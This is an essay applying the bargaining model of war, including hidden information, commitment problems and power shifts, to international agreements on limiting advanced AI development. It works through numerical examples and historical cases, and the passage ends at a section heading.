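# Hidden Information and the Inability to Commit as Obstacles to Agreements on Advanced AI

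## Why two rivals can miss a deal both would prefer

The bargaining model of war treats a conflict between two states as a negotiation over something both want, such as territory, influence or trade. They can divide it by agreement, or one can try to take it by force, and the possibility of force shapes the talks even if neither side uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling described most conflicts as bargaining situations in 1960, and political scientists later built formal models on the idea, which they use mainly to explain why bargaining fails. Most of the explanations involve one of two obstacles: a state hides something its rival would need to know, or a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once its position has improved.

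Researchers have begun to apply the model to advanced AI, meaning systems that would outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States are openly trying to build such systems, some actors in other countries want them too, and each government has reason to fear what a rival would do with them. A deal that slowed the race or reassured whoever fell behind might leave all of them safer. Whether they could reach one depends on the same two obstacles, hidden information and the inability to commit.

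### The inefficiency puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and goods. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding those losses. Theorists call this the inefficiency puzzle: why do rational leaders ever fight if some division always suits both sides better than war?

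No world government stops states from using force, which explains why war is possible but not why two rivals fight when both would prefer a deal. A state may expect to gain more from a war than it would lose, but that does not explain the fighting either, because its rival would usually do better to concede that gain than to fight over it.

In a simple example, two states, A and B, contest a prize worth 1. If they fight, A's chance of winning, called its probability of prevailing, is 0.5. Fighting also destroys a tenth of the prize, which is the cost of conflict, so the winner collects 0.9. Each state can therefore expect an average of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from war, and prefers any share above 0.45 to fighting. Since the two shares add up to 1, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 leaves both better off than war would. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and its width, 0.1,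 equals the cost of conflict.

If A's probability of winning rises to 0.7, A can expect 0.63 from a war and B only 0.27, so A would no longer accept an even split. The bargaining range has moved but not closed, and A's share can now fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.73. A stronger state will demand better terms, and the weaker one is better off granting them than fighting.

Fearon states this more generally. Let *p* be A's probability of prevailing, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's cost of war relative to the value it places on the prize. If neither state likes or dislikes a gamble for its own sake, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. With even odds and a tenth of the prize destroyed, each cost is 0.05 and the formula gives the range above.

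The cost terms also reflect resolve, which is how much cost and risk a state will accept rather than give way. A state that cares a great deal about the prize treats the same casualties as a smaller loss, so it holds out for more. If A's cost fell from 0.05 to 0.02, the least it would accept would rise from 0.45 to 0.48.

The result rests on three assumptions. Both states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Their leaders must not prefer an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half of it. And the prize must be divisible finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Because these assumptions are not very demanding, a convincing explanation of war between rational states has to show what keeps them from finding a division inside the range, or from agreeing to it.

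### Hidden information and promises that will not hold

Fearon found two explanations that pass this test. One starts from private information, which is what one side knows about its own capabilities or resolve and the other does not. Private information can lead to war because each state gains by misrepresenting it. Without that incentive, the states could tell each other what they know.

Suppose A announces that it has a secret weapon that lifts its chances of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. If B believed such announcements and conceded 0.65, an A with no weapon would make them too. B therefore has good reason to discount the claim, even when it is true. It must choose between a generous offer that concedes too much to a weak A and a smaller one that a strong A will refuse. If B holds to an even split and the weapon exists, A fights, although both would have preferred a division of 0.65 to 0.35.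 This is an information problem. A bargaining range exists, but the two sides miss it because A cannot make its true claim believable.

States also have reasons to hide strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, provided that it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, and sharing that knowledge might have persuaded the Russians to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its forces, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

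Fearon's other explanation does not depend on hidden information. Suppose the odds are even again, but both states know that A's probability of prevailing will rise to 0.7 next year and stay there. This expected change is called a power shift, with A as the rising side and B as the declining side. An even split suits both today. Next year, however, A will be able to insist on at least 0.63, leaving B with at most 0.37. By fighting now, B could expect 0.45, and a victory would settle the matter permanently. A would promise to respect the even split forever to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but both know that A will gain by breaking that promise next year. If B's disadvantage will last long enough, nothing A can give B today makes up for it, and B prefers to fight. This requires the power shift to be large and fast compared with what war destroys, a condition that later theorists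 made exact.

That is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to agree because both know that one of them would later gain by breaking the deal. In Fearon's account, neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. The declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Attack, sabotage or pressure for this reason is called preventive action.

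A commitment problem can also arise when striking first brings a large advantage, because each side is then always tempted to break the peace. It can arise too when the two sides dispute something that itself confers power, such as strategic high ground. Conceding it strengthens the other side and encourages it to demand more. AI seems likely to raise the same problem, because computing chips or models that one state gives up would strengthen the other in later rounds of bargaining.

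Fearon also suggested that rivals might fight because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be split, though he thought this explanation weaker. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treated this as a commitment problem too. He argued that two states could always draw lots for the prize, at the odds a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting, so all they lack is a way to hold the loser to the result.

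### What states would bargain over in AI

Most proposals for AI agreements would limit development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a future in which rival governments restrict the size of new training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. The restriction could range from a mild limit that slows the race to a full stop, and either would buy time for work on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting some research as well. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

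States could also leave development alone and bargain over use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival with powerful AI, even if it could. States could also bargain over the benefits. A leading state might offer its rivals income or access to its systems in return for accepting its lead. Such payments matter to the theory because they are one way Fearon thought states could make almost any dispute divisible.

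Discussions of such deals often confuse transparency, verification and enforcement, which can be illustrated with a cap on the size of training runs. Transparency means letting others see capabilities, plans or conduct, whether or not a rule requires it. For example, a government might publish the size of its own runs or let foreign scientists visit its data centres. Verification means checking by inspection, sensors or records that a stated fact is true or a promise is being kept, as when inspectors examine chips and electricity records to establish that no run has exceeded the cap. Unlike transparency, verification needs a definite claim to check. Enforcement means making a breach do the violator more harm than good, for instance through sanctions that outweigh the value of a larger model.

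A state could be open about its programme without anyone being able to confirm the details. It could also submit to perfect inspection under a treaty that has no penalty for leaving. The 2025 proposal on superintelligence lists verification and enforcement as distinct sets of measures, and suggests that governments start with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement.

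### The expected shift in power

The commitment problem described above depends on a shift in power, and some writers expect AI to cause a very large one. They expect this mainly because a lead in AI may grow as a system that is good at AI research helps design a better one, which helps design the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this view and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who holds that if progress accelerated sharply, a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The leader might then use its advantage to develop new weapons or to launch cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back.

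The most extreme form of this prospect is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival and keep doing so. Patell and Guest, who use a similar definition, write that it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. To gain one, a state would need to reduce the harm it could expect from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly says that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly, and specialists dispute whether AI could do that. It also points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer might gain no decisive military advantage at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to human-level AI, adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm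 a rival that had only today's systems but not one that was slightly behind. How far a lead can grow also depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which nobody knows.

These doubts weaken the case for expecting total dominance, but they do less to remove the bargaining problem. In the worked example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 was enough to undo a fair deal, though it falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest argue that foreign governments may be tempted into preventive action if they fear an American breakthrough strongly enough, even if the breakthrough is not technically possible. They also argue that a government needs less reassurance to hold back if it is unsure whether it will be dominated.

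### Which obstacle does more information remove?

Much of the policy discussion on AI concerns how to check what a rival is doing, in the hope that openness and inspection would make agreement possible. That hope is understandable when the obstacle is hidden information. If B could inspect A's secret weapon, the two could settle at 0.65 without fighting.

Better information does less to solve the commitment problem. Fearon's example comes from 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon judged such a promise too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing, even leaving aside the difficulty of monitoring it. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a bolder policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Perfect knowledge of Russian conduct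 would only have confirmed Austria's fears.

Patell and Guest make the same distinction for AI. If the United States could remove the danger of preventive conflict just by conveying its real intentions, the problem is purely one of information. If the United States would gain by going back on its word, then either its incentives or what it is able to do must change.

In practice, however, better information may also ease a commitment problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices built into AI chips to check or limit how the chips are used, addresses the objection that AI agreements would collapse because each side could gain by cheating. It replies that a well-verified agreement makes it harder for a cheater to build a large lead, which reduces the gain from cheating. This works only if the dangerous lead comes from a breach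 that inspectors can find in time. If a state's advantage grows while it keeps every rule, inspectors have nothing to report, and its rivals must still decide whether to trust what it will do when it is stronger.

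## Models in which the obstacle is hidden information

Powell observed in 2006 that most formal work on war over the previous decade had focused on private information. The usual starting point is a negotiation in which one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. Theorists call this the take-it-or-leave-it model, or the ultimatum game.

Suppose a state that is behind in AI, the follower, makes such an offer to the state ahead of it, the leader. If the follower knew exactly how strong the leader was, it would offer the smallest share the leader would accept, and the two would never fight. Fighting becomes possible when the follower has to guess the leader's strength.

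### The trade-off between a better share and a risk of refusal

Suppose the follower knows only that the leader's chance of prevailing is either 0.5 or 0.8, and thinks the two equally likely. Theorists call a player's hidden trait a type if it matters to the other player, so the leader here has two possible types. Conflict destroys a tenth of the prize, as before. A leader with a chance of 0.5 can therefore expect 0.45 of the prize from conflict and will settle for that much, while a leader with a chance of 0.8 can expect 0.72 and will refuse anything less.

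Only offers of 0.45 and 0.72 are worth considering, because anything in between gives the weaker leader more than it needs and still fails to satisfy the stronger one. Either type of leader accepts 0.72, which leaves the follower 0.28. The weaker type also accepts 0.45, which leaves the follower 0.55, but the stronger type fights. The follower then has a 0.2 chance of winning the 0.9 that survives, which is worth 0.18. The low offer therefore gives the follower 0.365 on average, more than the 0.28 from the high offer, so a follower that cares only about its average result will make the low offer, although this leads to conflict half the time.

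This is the risk-return trade-off. The more a state offers, the less likely it is to end up fighting, but the less it keeps if the other side accepts. The follower's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to face the stronger leader and on how destructive conflict would be. In this example, it would switch to the safe offer if it thought this probability was above about 73%, or if conflict destroyed more than about 23% of the prize.

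If inspectors establish the leader's real chance of winning before the follower makes its offer, the follower offers 0.45 to the weaker leader and 0.72 to the stronger one. Both accept, so conflict never occurs, and the follower keeps 0.415 on average.

| What the follower offers | Follower's result if the leader's chance is 0.5 | Follower's result if it is 0.8 | Average | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
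| 0.72 in either case | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | None |
| 0.45 in either case | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.365 | One half |
| What the verified chance requires | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.415 | None |

Verification gives the follower 0.05 more than the gamble does, because it avoids an even chance of a conflict that would destroy 0.1. The leader gains nothing, since it ends up with the same 0.45 or 0.72 with or without verification. That follows from letting the follower make the only offer, but it suggests that in practice a leader has little reason to admit inspectors unless it receives part of what inspection saves.

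Real negotiations are rarely this simple. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) studied a wide range of procedures in which one side has private information, including long exchanges of proposals. For each result that such a procedure could produce, they found a single ultimatum with the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. Their finding does not cover surprise attacks or other cases in which the way a state bargains changes what it could win by fighting. Hidden information can also lead to a delayed agreement instead of war or an immediate deal, as in the model in Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*

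### Why announcements do not settle the matter

If the leader announced its strength, the follower would learn nothing, because a weak leader would make the same claim, as with the secret weapon in the earlier example. The follower would therefore make the same low offer.

Fearon proved a general version of this. In his model, one state could make any announcement before the other made its demand, and the announcement itself harmed neither. The announcement changed neither the demand nor the risk of war. His proof does not cover cases in which the state making the demand chooses at random among several demands, though he suspected that no such cases arise.

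Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning did little to change German minds. The German chancellor concealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, partly to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

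Patell and Guest describe private American assurances about powerful AI as "cheap talk", the theorists' term for statements that require no sacrifice to make, but they think sustained diplomatic contact can still provide some evidence of intentions. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, also found that talk can convey more than Fearon did. In his model, both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict, whereas in the ultimatum game the side making the offer can keep them all. A state that makes a high demand then seems more willing to fight, even though making the demand requires no sacrifice. Demanding more is no longer the obvious choice for every type of state, because even a credible high demand might fail. So whether talk is useful depends partly on how the two sides would divide the gains from peace.

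### Why a strong state may hide its strength

In late 1950, China hid its military strength, even though a leader with a chance of 0.8 seems to have every reason to prove its advantage. American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted them to stop. It warned them through government newspapers and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but made no visible preparations for war. American officials concluded that China would probably stay out. But more than 300,000 Chinese troops had secretly crossed into North Korea, while American commanders estimated no more than about 70,000. The Chinese counterattack defeated the American offensive.

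Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explained this with a variant of the ultimatum game. A state that refuses a demand can pay to mobilise more forces before the fighting starts, which is worthwhile only if its opponent is strong. A strong state making a demand therefore wants the other side to believe it is strong while they negotiate but to doubt this if they fight. Slantchev showed that a strong state will sometimes make the same modest demand a weak state would, giving up a better deal for an advantage in battle. The explanation assumes that China would have preferred to deter the Americans, but some historians think it wanted the war.

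If strong states sometimes hide their strength, a rival cannot treat silence as proof of weakness. States might hide what their AI systems can do, too. A government whose systems had found a way into a rival's military networks would lose that advantage by demonstrating it, because the rival would repair the flaw. It might also fear that a display of strength would prompt a rival to speed up its own programme or attack first.

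### Signals that cost something

When words are not enough, a state can sometimes show its strength or resolve by doing something that a weaker or less resolved state would not find worthwhile. Theorists call this a costly signal. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they broke them.

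A signal of strength has to cost a weak state more than a strong one. Suppose the leader and the follower would share the savings from peace equally, so that a leader known to be weak receives 0.50 and one known to be strong receives 0.77. A weak leader that passes for a strong one gains 0.27. A strong leader gains only 0.05 by being recognised as strong, because it could get 0.72 by fighting. A signal that cost both types the same would fail, since a weak leader would accept any cost that a strong one would. To work, the signal must cost a strong leader less than 0.05 and a weak one more than 0.27. A test that only a very capable AI system can pass might meet this condition, if a weak leader could not pass it however much it spent.

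Signals of resolve are more dangerous. Fearon points out that an action that creates a real risk of war distinguishes resolved states from others very well, because a resolved state fears the risk less. But the signal may cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Some signals also change the balance of power. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilising an army costs a state money whatever happens next, and also raises its chance of winning. He found that bluffing remains possible in that case. New data centres would similarly show that a government is serious about AI while making it stronger. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argued that a strong state can instead signal by deliberately reducing its own effectiveness in combat. A leader in AI might similarly leave computing power idle, provided that only a state with a comfortable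 lead could take that risk.

### Hidden capabilities and hidden resolve

Two states may disagree about the odds of winning a war, or agree on the odds but misjudge how much the other will endure. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, compared these two kinds of uncertainty. They asked what any negotiating procedure could achieve as long as each state remained free to reject the result and fight.

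When only resolve is hidden, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by proposing a division that matches the known odds of winning a war. If the odds are even, each state gets half, whereas by fighting it could expect only half minus its own costs, whatever those are. Such a settlement gives a resolved state no better terms than an irresolute one. Fey and Ramsay showed that any procedure in which more resolved states expect to do better must carry some chance of war.

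Hidden strength is harder to deal with. A settlement that always avoids war must again treat every type alike, or weak states would imitate strong ones. In the example, the stronger leader needs 0.72, so the weaker leader must get 0.72 too, which leaves the follower 0.28. The follower does not know which type it faces, but it can expect an average of 0.315 from fighting, so it would refuse. No procedure can guarantee peace here unless it brings in new evidence or new resources. An outside power could close the gap by adding at least 0.035 to the prize, and Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might provide such subsidies. If war is costly enough, the problem disappears because the follower prefers the poor terms to fighting.

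Hidden strength is thus the greater danger in these models, but inspection can uncover it. Officials can count tanks or chips and watch weapons tests, whereas they cannot directly measure how many losses a government would accept. Past behaviour and costly signals provide some evidence of that, but a government may care more about one dispute than another, and its leaders change.

### What states could hide in an AI negotiation

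Computing power is the easiest AI capability to inspect. Large data centres take up space and draw a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count the chips inside them. Undisclosed models are harder to inspect, because a developer may use a system internally long before releasing it, or never release it. The developer can show that system to inspectors, who can measure its abilities imperfectly, but the developer cannot easily prove that it has no better system. A strong leader can therefore show that it is strong more easily than a weak leader can show that it is weak.

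Algorithmic methods, the techniques that determine how much capability a developer gets from its chips, are even harder to inspect. Two countries with identical data centres could produce very different models if one had found a better way to train them. That country could prove its advantage by explaining the method, but doing so would also give the method to its rival. Similarly, Japan could not have described its war plans to Russia in 1904 without spoiling them.

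*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that what each side would want from an agreement may depend heavily on that gap. Outsiders can estimate the gap only from the models they are able to test, so hidden models or methods could make their estimate too high or too low.

In AI, resolve is mainly the willingness to risk an accident or a war. A government that worries less about an unrestrained race expects to lose less if talks fail and can hold out for better terms, so governments have a reason to seem calmer than they are. But a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Leaders have accepted very large risks before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a report that President Kennedy put the odds that the Cuban Missile Crisis would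 lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The paper assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would probably all believe AI is dangerous. That is plausible for governments already negotiating, but it sets aside much of what a negotiator would need to find out.

Some of the uncertainty about AI is shared, since nobody knows how much military power a lead would bring. Shared uncertainty need not prevent a deal. If the leader in the example did not know its own chance either, it would value conflict at the average of 0.585 and accept that share. The follower would keep 0.415, the same as its average with perfect verification, and they would not fight. Hidden information causes trouble because one side knows more than the other, so an inspection from which only the leader learned something new about its own strength could make agreement harder.

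This reasoning assumes that states with the same evidence reach the same estimate. Fearon conceded that real analysts may not, because war is complicated and people differ in how well they cope with complexity. He thought these differences might cause more disagreements about relative power than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that it must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which they had, although they often revised their view of an opponent's resolve. If the same is true of AI, giving both governments the same test results might not lead them to the same estimate.

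### Powell's objection

Most of these models begin with a negotiation that would always end peacefully if both sides knew everything, and then add hidden information. Powell considered this a serious weakness. In the example, a follower that knows it faces the stronger leader prefers conceding 0.72 and keeping 0.28 to fighting for 0.18. The difference is always the tenth that conflict would destroy, so the follower would concede however much the leader's strength required. The models thus imply that a state will always make the concessions needed to avoid conflict once it knows how large they must be.

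Powell thought hidden information explained some wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Hidden information might explain how such wars start, but after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Better information can also lead to war by removing the doubt that kept a state negotiating. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

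Powell credited the informational models with fundamental insights, but he argued that some pairs of states would fight even if neither had hidden information, and that a theory of war must allow for such cases. He attributed many of these conflicts to the commitment problem that a large, rapid shift in power creates. A follower that inspected the leader's AI programme and found such a shift under way might be more inclined to attack because of what it had learned.

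## Models in which the obstacle is the inability to commit

Powell isolated the commitment problem by studying negotiations with no hidden information. Both sides know how strong each is now, how strong each will become, and how much a conflict would destroy. He then worked out how large and fast a shift in power must be to make agreement impossible.

### What a rising side can credibly promise

In Powell's model, the two sides divide a stream of benefits instead of a single prize. Every period brings something worth 1, such as a year's income from a territory, and they must agree how to share it. Both prefer benefits now to benefits later, so a benefit due next period is worth only a fraction *δ*, the discount factor, of the same benefit today. The whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*), which is 10 if *δ* is 0.9.

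The model makes four further assumptions. Neither side can bind itself to a future division of the benefits. Either side can use force at any time to secure an expected share of all future benefits. Using force destroys part of the benefits. The share that each side could secure by force changes over time.

Suppose that the leader is gaining strength and the follower is losing it. Let *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) be the value of what the leader could secure by force in period *t*, and *M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) the same for the follower. To prevent an attack, the leader has to offer the follower at least *M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*). It can hand over all of this period's benefits, which are worth 1. It can also promise part of the later benefits. But from the next period on it could secure *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1) by force, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. The most it can credibly promise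 out of the future is therefore *B* − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1), discounted by *δ* because it comes later. The follower will fight if

*M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) > 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1)].

This period's benefits and all later ones make up the whole stream, so 1 + *δB* = *B*. Subtracting *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

*δM*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>F</sub>(*t*)].

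The left side is how much more the leader will be able to secure by force one period later. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the stream after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when this shift is larger than the surplus.

### The leader and the follower with nothing hidden

In the earlier example, the follower did not know whether the leader's chance of prevailing was 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose instead that both know the chance is 0.5 now and will be 0.8 from the next period on. Conflict still destroys a tenth of the value, and the discount factor is 0.9.

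The follower can expect an average of 0.45 per period if it fights now. From the next period on, the leader could secure 0.72 per period by force, so it will leave the follower no more than 0.28. Even if the leader gave the follower all of this period's benefits, the follower would receive 1 now and a later stream worth at most 2.52 today, for a total of 3.52, or an average of 0.352 per period. This is less than 0.45, so the follower fights. In the terms of the condition, the shift is worth 1.98, which exceeds the surplus of 1.

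This leaves both sides worse off, because a steady even split would have given each of them 0.5. But once the leader's chance reached 0.8, it would gain by breaking that deal. If the leader gave up everything in the first period, it would need to leave the follower only about 0.39 per period afterwards to keep the peace. The leader would then get 0.61 per period, less than the 0.72 it could secure by fighting, and the follower knows this.

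How large a shift causes conflict depends on how destructive the conflict would be and how much the two sides care about the future. The smallest shift that makes agreement impossible, starting from even odds, is:

| Share of the value that conflict destroys | Smallest shift, discount factor 0.9 | Smallest shift, very patient players |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
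| 30% | None | 0.43 |
| One-third or more | None | None |

Patience makes conflict more likely because the follower's losses all lie in the future. Very patient players fight if the shift, multiplied by the fraction of value that survives a conflict, exceeds the fraction that conflict destroys.

If conflict destroys at least a third of the value, no shift in power is large enough to make the follower fight today. Even a leader certain of winning later could insist on at most two-thirds, because a conflict would leave it no more than that. The follower would keep at least a third, and it could expect at most a third from fighting today at even odds.

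A war between nuclear powers would very likely destroy more than that, so on these numbers a power shift alone should not cause one. Sabotage or a cyberattack would destroy far less, and the table suggests that a small shift might be enough to cause either. But the model assumes that force settles the division for good. An attack that only delayed a rival's AI programme by a year would gain the follower much less than a permanent settlement would.

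The thresholds also assume that the follower keeps all the savings from peace after the shift. If the leader kept them, leaving the follower no more than it could win by fighting, a rise of about 0.07 would be enough to cause conflict in the example with a discount factor of 0.9. Conflict is therefore certain when Powell's condition holds, but it can also happen when the condition doesn't hold.

In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell pointed out that part of the leader's difficulty is that it can give the follower only what it has today. Borrowing or foreign aid could ease the problem by letting the leader hand over more at once. In the example, the leader falls short by 0.98, about one more period's benefits. Conflict is also more likely in bad times, when the leader has less to hand over.

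### Preventive war, first strikes and disputes over sources of power

Powell showed that the inefficiency condition explains the fighting in all three of Fearon's commitment problems: a rival that is growing stronger, an advantage in striking first, and a dispute over something that confers power.

In the example of the leader and the follower, growing strength leads to preventive war. A first-strike advantage can also shift power, even if neither country is growing. Suppose the odds are even overall, but whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.6, and conflict destroys a tenth of a prize worth 1. Each side can then expect 0.54 from attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both that much. A side that spends today negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which lowers its own chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. Powell treated this as a shift in power of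 0.2. For very patient players, the threshold is the same as for preventive war, so in this example they cannot agree once the shift exceeds 0.11.

Powell's examples of disputes over sources of power are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In a 1996 paper, Fearon found that a state in such a dispute may make the first concession rather than fight at the outset. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can keep demanding the most that the other will concede without fighting, and the two never go to war.

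Fighting breaks out if a single concession makes the other side's odds of winning jump, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river line might. How large the jump must be depends on who sets the terms. Powell found that if the state making the concessions sets them, and both states are very patient, the probability of winning has to jump by more than 0.11 when conflict destroys a tenth of the value. If the state demanding the concessions sets them, a jump of any size can be enough. A government might transfer AI chips to a rival gradually, in small lots, and both could adjust as it did so. It could not transfer a powerful model gradually, because a rival that receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the whole capability at once.

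Powell also described a commitment problem that arises without any shift in power. Peace is expensive if each side must keep arming to deter the other. When two very patient states together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy, measured as shares of the same stream of benefits, at least one of them would rather fight now in the hope of never having to pay for deterrence again. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, writing to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, or into "some form of dictatorial government". An AI race that absorbed a large part of national income for decades could create the same temptation to fight.

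### Slow shifts

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) found that a relatively slow shift in power can cause war if it persists, and that the war may come only after some delay. Powell's condition compares one period with the next. Krainin's model, which also has no hidden information, allows power to shift over any number of periods, and the condition he derived from it predicts war in more cases.

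The worked example can be adapted to show why. Suppose a period is a month and the discount factor is 0.99, so a benefit a year away counts for about 0.89 of the same benefit today. The leader's chance of winning a fight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in 26 equal monthly steps of little more than 0.01 each, whereas Powell's one-period condition would require a step of about 0.12. But even if the leader gave up all of its benefits until the rise was complete, the follower could expect an average of only 0.446 per month, against 0.45 from fighting at the start. The follower fights because the new balance of power will last much longer than the concessions. With the original discount factor of 0.9, spreading the rise over three periods would make a deal possible.

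When the jump is further off, the attack can come later. If both sides expect the leader's chance of winning to stay at 0.5 for three periods and reach 0.8 in the fourth, the follower does better to share the benefits peacefully at first and attack in the third period. Years of calm between a leader and a follower in AI would therefore not show that the problem had gone away if both expected a breakthrough later.

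### Bargaining over power itself

These models take the shift in power as given. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why the rising state does not give up some of the strength that alarms its rival. He first reproduced the usual result in a two-period model in which states bargain only over territory. When he let them also bargain over resources that affect who would win a war, such as weapons, war never happened in the model, however large or fast the shift would have been. The states could always agree to keep the present balance of power and divide the territory to match it.

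In the example, the leader would agree to hold its chance at 0.5, and each side would receive 0.5 per period instead of the 0.45 it could expect from conflict. The leader could keep part of its gain, since a deal would still be possible if its chance rose to about 0.67. A cap on training runs would be a bargain of this kind, because it limits the source of the leader's future power as well as how the leader uses that power. This solution depends on the model's assumptions that both states know how the resources are divided and that the division holds until the next period. If the leader could secretly keep part of its capability, or rebuild it within weeks, giving it up would not change the follower's prospects.

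Chadefaux argued that states have often made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his country's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the Second World War, France and West Germany placed coal and steel, the basic materials of war production, under a common authority. This let the German economy grow while making it harder to turn that growth into a surprise military advantage. Chadefaux suspected that many more cases leave no trace, because states that expect an alarmed reaction never build up their forces. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

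Many dangerous shifts in power also result from choices that a state could make differently. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and German economies were growing quickly relative to the American economy, but neither country chose to build a powerful military or acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them a threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have changed its position suddenly. Governments and companies likewise choose how fast to develop AI, so they could bargain over the pace.

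Chadefaux also described several conditions under which bargaining over power fails, most of which apply to AI. One is that the same thing provides both benefits and power, as territory does. Fearon had assumed that both states value the future equally. Chadefaux showed that war can occur if the rising state values it less, because that state will not make the large sacrifices today that would protect its rival later. He suggested that China might be unwilling to reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Advanced AI probably also provides both benefits and power, since a government that gave up data centres to reassure a rival would lose what they add to the economy. Chadefaux admitted that this part of his theory is hard to check, because nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future.

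Some capabilities also come only in large units. A state cannot acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side itself. A state cannot hand back other capabilities, such as knowledge, training and morale. Chadefaux did not consider this a serious obstacle, because these qualities mostly add to the effect of material strength, and a state can always reduce its power by giving up enough material. By this reasoning, an AI leader that could not unlearn a better training method could still give up chips, but it would have to give up more of them each time its methods improved.

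A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against its other rivals. In Chadefaux's three-state model, such a state may prefer to fight the first rival if its dealings with another matter more. The model leaves out alliances, so it shows only that this problem can arise. An American concession to China on AI might similarly weaken the United States against countries outside the agreement.

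Domestic politics can also prevent agreements. The Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi faced an assassination attempt in 1930 after signing a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. Even if a leader survives such opposition, a successor may abandon the promised reductions. Powell added that a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole, if winning would make the faction more likely to stay in power.

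### Threats that keep the peace

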